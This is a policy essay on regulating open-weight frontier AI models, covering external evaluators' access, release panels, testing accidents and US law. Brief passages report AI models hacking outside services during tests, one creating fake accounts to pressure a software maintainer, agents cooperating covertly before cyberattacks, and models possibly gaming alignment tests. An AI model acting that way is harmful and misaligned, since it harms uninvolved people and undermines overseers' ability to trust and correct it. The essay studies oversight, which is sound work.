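Bengio wants several laboratories to avoid a single point of failure. If one lost control of its AI, or democracy collapsed in its country, the others would have systems of similar ability. The laboratories would have to share their progress with one another to keep up. But they would keep much of their research secret from everyone else, because attackers could use published details to get round the defences.

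This secrecy makes the network a weak substitute for the scrutiny that publication allows. Bengio's article *For true AI governance, we need to avoid a single point of failure* calls for oversight by a national regulator, civil society, independent academics and the international community. Some of these overseers would have to trust the laboratories' account of the secret work unless they were allowed to see it.

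Sharing weights also creates more places from which someone could steal them, just as each extra recipient of a downloaded model makes a leak more likely. The laboratories could share only methods and test results, but each would then have to pay to train its own models.

Bengio designed the network to build defensive AI, not to decide whether other organisations may release their models. Its staff could still help evaluators design tests, since they would understand the strongest models without working for a company that sells them. But they should not make the release decision, because a laboratory that develops models is not a neutral judge of another organisation's models.

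Bengio's later essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), lists three dangers: destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control over AI. In response, he wants societies to manage the most powerful AI as a global public good.

### Regulation, inspection, chips and a joint project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that would reinforce one another.

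1. **National regulators.** A company would notify its government before a very large training run, and later might need approval for it. Independent bodies would test the finished model. The regulator could then authorise its release, ask for more tests or require changes.
2. **An International AI Agency.** Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would set common standards, check that countries and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits of the technology.
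3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, it would restrict exports. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.
4. **An allied partnership.** The United States, its allies and leading companies would share the cost of training the most advanced models, much as several countries shared the cost of the F-35 fighter aircraft.

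Belfield describes methods that show whether a chip is in use without revealing what it is calculating, so inspectors would not have to read a company's secrets. Engineers could also design chips that begin a large training run only after every party has approved it, which he compares to "distributing a veto". In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy advanced AI.

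These controls work best on training, which needs huge numbers of rare chips. They work much less well on published weights, because people need far fewer chips to run or fine-tune a finished model, and an inspector at a large data centre would not see them do it. Only the national regulator's power over releases would directly stop a company from publishing a dangerous model.

The plan also depends on which countries join. Belfield expected an agency of American allies to be more likely than one that included China, and assumed that open-source groups could not afford to train the most advanced models. Yet most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, despite American limits on chip exports, so an agency without China would have no authority over their release.

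Belfield acknowledges that countries may resent the chip agreement for unfairly allowing some of them a powerful technology and denying it to others, a common complaint about the nuclear treaty. He wants the agency to help other countries with skills, computing power and access to AI. The IAEA has a similar duty to promote peaceful nuclear energy, and 178 countries have joined it. That offer will persuade governments only if the benefits are substantial and are delivered as reliably as inspections are carried out.

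These institutions may also take too long to build. Belfield expects the ones he proposes to take years or decades, and the IAEA agreed on its standard inspection rules about thirteen years after its founding. Open-weight models have recently taken only four to seven months to match the hacking abilities of withheld models, so national regulators would have to start without waiting for the international agency.

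The joint project would also need much better security than companies had when Belfield wrote. He cites a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND and says no company had reached the third level, where security could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Training the strongest models at one heavily guarded site would leave fewer places to attack, but a successful thief would gain more.

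Belfield compared private, national and allied projects. In his own judgement, the allied project ranks first on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. He also notes that the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and high costs.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

None of these designs defines exactly when a model becomes too dangerous to publish. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 addresses that question for open-weight models close to the best available. It covers misuse and accidents but leaves out the danger that AI will escape human control, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that danger.

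The framework uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early signs of danger. To judge how close a model is to them, a developer considers four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment (E):** where people use the model, and what rules and monitoring apply there. A developer can control this for a hosted model but not for a downloaded one.
- **Threat source (T):** who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model. Open weights reach everyone from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources like the developer's own.
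- **Enabling capability (C):** what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get from the model by altering it.
- **Societal resilience (R):** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on DNA orders.

E, T and C determine how much risk a release creates, and R determines how much of it society can absorb. The model crosses the threshold when:

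risk from E, T and C together > what R can absorb

Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement but give no way to calculate either side. An invented example shows why the same capability crosses the threshold sooner when the weights are open. Suppose defenders can cope with ten successful cyberattacks a year, and each attack that uses the model has a 10 per cent chance of success.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
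|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks each year (T) | 200 | 500, because more people can get a version without refusals |
| Share the host blocks (E) | 90% | None |
| Attacks that go ahead | 20 | 500 |
| Chance that each succeeds (C) | 10% | 10% |
| Successful attacks | 2 | 50 |
| Number defenders can cope with (R) | 10 | 10 |

The hosted model is well within the limit, but the open-weight model is at five times the limit. The open-weight model's success rate would have to fall to 2 per cent to meet the limit, while the hosted model's could rise to 50 per cent without exceeding it. If better defences allowed society to cope with 50 successful attacks, the developer could publish the weights and stay within the limit. Publication may itself improve those defences, and Tse and colleagues say the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers gain new abilities.

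The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that people have altered to remove safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting sites | Releases the model in stages, gives access to vetted researchers or approved users, or hosts it while considering publication |
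| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones release until it has assessed the model again |

If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, hosting sites, security teams and governments have to limit the damage. Under the framework, developers should also retest a model if they change its training, its tools or how they release it.

The zones are clearly better than a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing, but a developer could easily put its own model in too low a zone. The framework sets no numerical limits for open-weight models and gives no outside body the power to change a classification. It presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example, although Z.ai made every decision itself. An independent regulator could classify models on the same four dimensions and publish its reasons.

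### An imagined model, from first test to refusal

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model called Heron. The regulator has already announced that nobody may publish the weights of a model that, after worst-case fine-tuning, completes more than 30 per cent of attacks on a standard simulated network.

1. **Weeks 1 and 2.** The company tests Heron. The ordinary version completes one attack in ten, but a version without refusals, trained further on hacking, completes six in ten. The company must report both results.
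2. **Weeks 3 to 6.** An independent evaluator fine-tunes Heron on the company's servers, so no new copy of the weights leaves the building. It makes 50 attempts, because ten leave too much to luck, and succeeds in 25.
3. **Week 7.** The regulator puts Heron in the yellow zone. The company may offer it through a monitored service but may not publish the weights. Teams that protect hospitals, power grids and widely used software get access first.
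4. **Week 8.** The access board approves a group of researchers. Most use a research API, while two teams that study the model's internal workings do so at a secure site. The company cannot exclude a team because it has criticised the company before.
5. **Week 10.** A release panel refuses publication for six months. It publishes the score, the limit, its reasons and the evidence that could change its decision.

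Without a time limit, a temporary refusal can easily become a permanent ban. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends that decisions to block or release a model have time limits and be as reversible as possible, and that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get access first.

Some evidence may have to stay secret. Third Way wants evaluators to consult intelligence agencies, which may know that a group is planning an attack. It also wants the evaluations to be as transparent as practicable. Heron's panel could publish the test results without explaining how the attacks worked. Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes turn classified findings into guidance that others can use. A security-cleared expert from outside government should check that guidance. Otherwise, an agency could block a model on evidence that nobody can challenge.

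### How the voting rule changes the result

The panel's members may disagree even if they trust the same test. A cybersecurity agency might think Heron's score understates what a determined attacker could do, while a research council might think real networks are much harder to break into than simulated ones.

Experts in biology have already disagreed in this way. Özcan and colleagues compare a report by the US National Academies with one by RAND. Both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without human expertise. But the National Academies focused on specialised design tools and favoured calm monitoring, while RAND examined general-purpose models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert ability.

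The voting rule determines which kind of mistake the panel is more likely to make. Suppose the panel has three members. Each recognises a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The developer's judgement is equally accurate.

| Rule | Chance of publishing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
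|---|---|---|
| Any one member can block | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| A majority can block | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| The developer decides | 20% | 10% |

If any one member can block a model, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.8 per cent. But the panel also blocks more than a quarter of safe models, and that share rises as the panel grows. A panel of ten countries, each with a veto, would block about 65 per cent of safe models.

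A panel that decides by majority vote makes both mistakes less often than the developer does alone, even though the developer judges as well as any panel member. In practice, the developer's commercial interests would probably make its judgement worse. If the panel only gives advice, the developer's row in the table still applies whenever the developer ignores that advice.

Having several members brings little advantage if they all rely on one evaluator's report, because they will then tend to make the same mistake, whatever the voting rule. Running two separate tests may therefore give more protection than adding two members.

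Large firms' influence affects the rules differently. If the company applying to publish controls one member who never objects, the chance of publishing a dangerous model rises to 4 per cent under the veto rule and to 36 per cent under majority voting. But a rival may want to keep a free competitor off the market. If it controls one member who always objects, the veto rule blocks every safe model, while majority voting blocks 19 per cent of them.

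A panel could combine the rules to limit both problems. Any member could delay publication for a short period, such as 60 days, to allow another test. A longer delay would need a majority. Each member would then have a chance to prevent an irreversible mistake, but no single member could keep a model closed for years.

### The review date

Six months after the refusal, the panel considers Heron again, and it needs a rule for what happens if it misses that date. If the refusal continues automatically, a slow or underfunded panel can keep a model closed without justifying the continued refusal. If the refusal ends automatically, a company can benefit from delaying the evaluator. The panel could extend the refusal once, for a month, and send the case to a court or minister if it still hasn't decided.

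The evaluator first repeats the worst-case test, using any better methods that researchers have found since. Suppose the altered Heron now completes 60 per cent of attacks on the original network but only 20 per cent on a version with the latest security updates. Defenders used their early access to find and fix many of the flaws that Heron exploited. Most organisations have installed the fixes, and another company has published a model with similar abilities.

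The regulator can then raise R in its assessment and move Heron to the green zone. It should base this decision more on the fixes than on the other company's model, because otherwise one careless release would be enough to justify the next. The company publishes the weights about eight months later than it first planned, and startups and researchers can then use them.

The panel could also refuse again if few organisations had installed the fixes, and say which systems remained exposed. If Heron's danger had been biological, little would probably have changed in six months. The panel might then set a longer interval and tie the next review to a specific event, such as a law that requires companies to screen DNA orders. Researchers would continue to work with Heron through the access board in the meantime.

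## What independent testing and outside scrutiny have achieved so far

Heron's access board and release panel are imaginary. In practice, AI companies invite evaluators to test their models, and since September 2026 two companies have promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators have told the public things it could not have learned from published weights, such as how fast one company is improving its models. They have done much less to replace the other benefits of publication.

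### What different kinds of access allow

An evaluator's findings depend on how much access the company gives it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes five kinds of access.

| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to questions | Run standard tests and try to trick the model by hand |
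| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use that information to guide attacks |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the developer's systems, without copying the weights | Fine-tune the model and study its internal states |
| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Company records, such as training data, code and internal test results | Trace a problem to its cause and decide what to test next |

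As far as the public knew in January 2024, companies that invited outside auditors had given them black-box access and a few documents. Casper and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts. If a model gives dangerous help in response to one prompt in a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 prompts at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one that does so. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful answer, and so search for the failure directly.

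A black-box auditor also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. If a hosted model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the refusal may come from the weights or from a filter on the company's servers. The difference is crucial when deciding whether to publish the weights, because the filter wouldn't be published with them. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

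Fine-tuning exposes abilities that questioning a model can miss. An auditor who could only question the original gpt-oss would have seen it score zero on OpenAI's biology test, but not what it could do after further training.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the necessary minimum. Questioning a system shows how it behaves in practice, works on any model, and carries less risk of a leak for the developer. These are good reasons to test every hosted product in the form that customers use. They don't apply to a model whose weights a developer is about to publish, because people will then use altered versions.

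De facto white-box access is the most promising kind of access for models that developers withhold. It lets an auditor do nearly everything that someone holding the weights could do, while the weights stay with the developer. Casper and colleagues suggest protecting the weights further with secure research sites and legal agreements, like those in other industries that use auditors. But unlike someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, the auditor still depends on the company, which can refuse a request or end the arrangement.

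### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside review of an AI company so far, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relied mainly on company records. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. The team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

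METR saw figures on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main published calculation uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, and gives a central estimate of 1.9 times. Other ways of doing the analysis give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4 times. METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

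Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

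Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator might therefore interpret it differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can examine it.

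Even so, the assessment showed that an earlier company report was less definite in its private version than in its public one. Anthropic wrote in the public version in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with that number, but hardly any reader would have guessed it. METR suggested that describing the acceleration as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

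METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publishing the models' weights would not have revealed this, because weights don't show how quickly a company is developing its next model. An evaluator with access to company records can therefore provide a kind of scrutiny that publishing weights never did.

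In May, before it had such deep access, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample and the questions were too weak to show much about overall risk. METR could review the report's reasoning because Anthropic had written it down for an outsider to examine.

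Some of these reviews had strict terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But readers would probably never have heard of a vetoed review, so the published ones can't show how often a veto makes a difference.

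METR has also stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and reported gaps in it in October.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading AI company give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan. Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that the evaluators would see what Anthropic's risk teams see and publish without its editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access.

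A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had started talks with Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations.

OpenAI moved more slowly and promised less. In September it published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these principles include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A short delay is sensible if a finding would help attackers. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

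Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms for the other three in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares two of the OpenAI pilots with METR's assessment of Anthropic, which began before the September promises.

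| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Main question | How much is AI speeding up research? | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour? |
| What the company may remove from the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
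| What else the evaluator can't publish | – | What employees say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may tell readers about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this and any redactions affected its conclusions |

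The companies chose all these evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but Transluce can't replace OpenAI's judgement with anyone else's. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

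Like METR, Transluce accepts no payment, and OpenAI covers only Transluce's computing and workspace. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the company, but an unpaid evaluator needs money from someone else and may not be able to afford a large team.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's terms. Outsiders can test a model that is on sale but not one that only OpenAI's staff use, and under this agreement they won't read Transluce's results about it either.

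Goodfire's arrangement is closer to ordinary contract work. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can use the findings to make improvements, and will publish some of what it learns. METR has more freedom. It can set its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour, but for now only in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't already approved. Von Arx argued that employees point out things outsiders have missed. An assessor that sees only the documents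 it requests may never learn that a more revealing one exists.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The pilots are too new to show whether OpenAI will do so. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots as valuable, voluntary work but judged that they did not fulfill Altman's promise.

None of these pilots tests for the abilities that most proposals to withhold weights are about. OpenAI's first assessments cover how models behave during training and internal use, and whether its safeguards would catch misbehaviour. SecureBio's role at Anthropic is more relevant, since SecureBio specialises in biological risks. The public has learned more about models' hacking abilities from AISI and CAISI, the two government institutes that tested Kimi K3 together.

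### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

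Two months after Gyges wrote this in September, METR published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, which weakens the suggestion that METR is too close to the company to criticise it. Gyges's points about staff and authority are harder to answer, because two and a half people can't follow everything that happens in a company that trains leading models, and Anthropic was free to ignore what they found. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because they act for the state. Amodei also wants governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and other proposals would make examiners compulsory too.

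Legal authority would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the danger that AI will escape human control. Accountants can certify a company's books because they agree on how to keep them, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine its developers. Good scores on a company's alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on them.

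Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence, so that others can examine the reasoning and standards can develop. Redactions do more damage without agreed standards, because readers need to see the basis for a result that depends on an evaluator's judgement. If everyone trusted a test, a company could reasonably publish only its result.

Hacking and biology are somewhat easier to test. A model either breaks into a simulated network or it doesn't, and two laboratories can compare their results. But the trials with beginners showed that even in these fields, a high score may be a poor guide to what people can do with the model in practice.

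### Accidents during testing

Hiring a specialist to test whether a model is dangerous can itself cause harm. In August 2026, Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a security flaw in another company's service. According to Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, Meta blamed its evaluation partner, whose mistake had given the model internet access.

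AISI, a government institute, had a similar accident in July 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its hacking safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often.

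These accidents happen partly because evaluators switch off a model's safeguards and give it hacking tools to find out the most it can do. The model may therefore be more dangerous during a test than at any time after its release. Keeping the weights secret doesn't help if the test computer is connected to the internet by mistake. OpenAI's models also attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, and Amodei acknowledges that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

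Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator that holds company secrets, or has access to the company's systems, gives spies a second place to attack. The evaluator is usually much smaller than the company and has less money for security.

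Publishing the weights would not avoid these dangers, because anyone who downloads a capable model can run it without safeguards on a computer connected to the internet. The accidents are a reason for stricter testing rules. Such rules could, for example, require an evaluator to prove that its test network is cut off from the outside before receiving a model that is good at hacking.

### What experts expected of audits

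Before any of these programmes existed, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts on AI and its risks about 27 measures that developers might take. Between 62 and 87 per cent agreed that outside audits before release would reduce risk, depending on which of four kinds of risk they were judging, and 98 per cent thought such audits technically feasible.

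Only a few other measures had as much support. Between 70 and 91 per cent of experts supported reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. Fewer, 51 to 78 per cent, supported having an outside body set limits that would halt a model's development or release. The ranges overlap, so the difference may not mean much, but it suggests that experts agree more readily on testing a model than on what should happen when it fails.

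The survey shows which measures informed people considered worth trying, but not whether audits work, because hardly anyone had experience of a deep one in 2024. Uuk and colleagues also list as a limitation that the survey assumed the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. The evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation, so the experts endorsed stronger oversight than now exists.

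The sample is another reason for caution. About 80 per cent of the experts came from universities and non-profit organisations, and only six of the 76 worked in industry, where people know most about the practical difficulties. At least 91 per cent of the experts rated each of the 27 measures as feasible, so the answers are little help in telling practical measures from impractical ones.

### How much evaluators have replaced

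Of the benefits of publishing a model's weights, scrutiny is the one that outside evaluators have replaced the most. At Anthropic, METR learned things that no one could have found in the weights. But it could publish only part of its evidence, and it was the only organisation that saw the rest.

By contrast, CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute had all reported on GLM-5.3 within about nine weeks of its publication. Publishing the weights allowed more people to examine the model, because they didn't need Z.ai's permission to test it. Anthropic, as a direct competitor, also had a strong incentive to look for faults. But these tests came too late to influence the release, whereas an evaluator inside a company can find a problem while there is still time to act.

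The new programmes are a poor replacement for public weights in research. OpenAI has admitted four organisations to its programme, each to study a subject agreed with the company. Casper and colleagues note that most academic work on evaluating AI has historically used models whose weights, data and methods were public. For example, Qi and colleagues could expose the weakness of the TAR model's tamper-resistant safeguards because Tamirisa's team had released the model.

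Qi's team had to fine-tune the model repeatedly, change how it received the questions, and publish a result that its makers might not like. A de facto white-box service could have allowed this in principle, but the team would first have had to persuade the model's owner to support a study likely to embarrass it. A researcher doing the same with Claude or GPT today would need an invitation from the developer, and the resulting report might lose its best evidence before publication.

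Outside tests have given defenders useful warnings but no tools. A hospital or a bank can use AISI's measurements to estimate how long it has before attackers can download a model as capable as Mythos, but it doesn't get a model to search its own software for flaws. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations that ability, but Anthropic ran the project and chose its members. Hugging Face may soon become an evaluator at Anthropic, which would give it a say in how Anthropic tests its models. It would still need a model on its own computers the next time someone broke in, because commercial models refused to help its investigators last time and they had to fall back on GLM-5.2.

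Outside scrutiny has done almost nothing for competition, and here the aims of publication and confidential oversight conflict. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because rivals could have learned from it. If the weights or training methods had been public, startups could have built on them and prices might have fallen, but the same information would have helped every other developer move faster. An evaluator has to keep a company's commercial secrets to get access, so it can't share the knowledge competitors would build on.

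Evaluators haven't made customers less dependent on the companies either. METR can tell the public how fast Anthropic is advancing, but it can't stop the company from raising prices, retiring a model or closing an account. When the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June, no evaluator could have restored customers' access, whereas a business running an open-weight model on its own machines could have kept working.

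## What governments require and propose

An evaluator inside a company can report that a model is dangerous but cannot stop the company from publishing its weights. A government could, but few have clear legal power to do so. The table shows the position as of early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Can an authority stop a release of weights? | On what test? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Possibly, through export controls, on uncertain legal grounds | None published | The Commerce Department |
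| California | No | None | The developer |
| European Union | Yes, if the developer offers the model in the EU | Whether a restriction is "necessary and appropriate" | The European Commission |
| China | Not under a published rule made for the purpose, though draft export controls could change this | Not settled | The commerce ministry, if the draft takes effect |

The entry for China probably understates the government's power, because officials there can pressure a company without a specific rule. No jurisdiction in the table generally requires developers to wait for approval before publishing weights, so a regulator that wants to stop a release has to notice it before the weights are out.

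### The United States: from monitoring to a voluntary review

In 2024 NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the federal government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them. It found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. A ban at that stage would have made the missing evidence harder to collect.

NTIA wanted the government to choose early signs of each danger, set a threshold for each sign, and plan its response in advance. It wanted officials to watch, among other things, the capability gap, which it called the "policymaking runway" because the gap shows how long they have to act. Restrictions work best before any open-weight model has a dangerous ability.

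For hacking, officials had only four to seven months to act in 2026. They can test a model in that time, but they can hardly write a regulation, consult the public and defend the result in court, so the regulation would have to be in place before the model exists.

NTIA also warned against judging models by size alone. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks, and some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of weights.

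If a danger crossed the threshold set for it, the government could forbid all public access to a model, allow only hosted access, or require hosting sites to keep the weights off their platforms. NTIA thought such measures would need significant evidence, and that controls on physical materials would sometimes work better. It did not settle whether existing export law would allow the restrictions on models or Congress would have to act.

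The government now does part of what NTIA recommended, since CAISI tests leading models and measures how far open-weight models lag behind them. But Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, made cooperation voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced models but decided not to publish it. So outsiders could not check whether the framework set a threshold at which the government would object to a release.

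The review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks this is a mistake and gives Meta as an example. Meta's closed-weight Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. That version would apparently escape the review, even though anyone could download it and Meta could no longer switch it off.

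Some people object that reviewing an open-weight model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that users can weaken closed-weight models too. A stronger answer is that officials could run a worst-case test, which doesn't rely on the safeguards.

MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to the industry's July campaign against restricting Chinese open-weight models. Some officials had suggested the restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. A ban on those grounds would have been a poor way to control danger, because it would have restricted models by country of origin, regardless of how dangerous they were.

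After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, members of Congress from both parties introduced a "kill switch" bill. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. For an open-weight model, the order would work only if the developer received it before publishing the weights.

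In October, Senator Maria Cantwell outlined a plan for compulsory safety standards and continuous independent testing of frontier AI (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, have promised comprehensive legislation. President Trump could veto it, and an academic interviewed in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects him to.

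California acted sooner with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law gives no official the power to stop a release. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

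### Three American proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over how fast the whole industry advances. Compulsory testing would affect open weights most directly. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the most advanced models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Stanton reports that the government could then block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public were unacceptable.

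In June Amodei wrote that the authorities should block or reverse unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July he asked for tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, so this power would presumably cover the publication of weights. An open-weight release can be blocked but not reversed, so the tests would have to come before publication and the developer would have to wait for the result.

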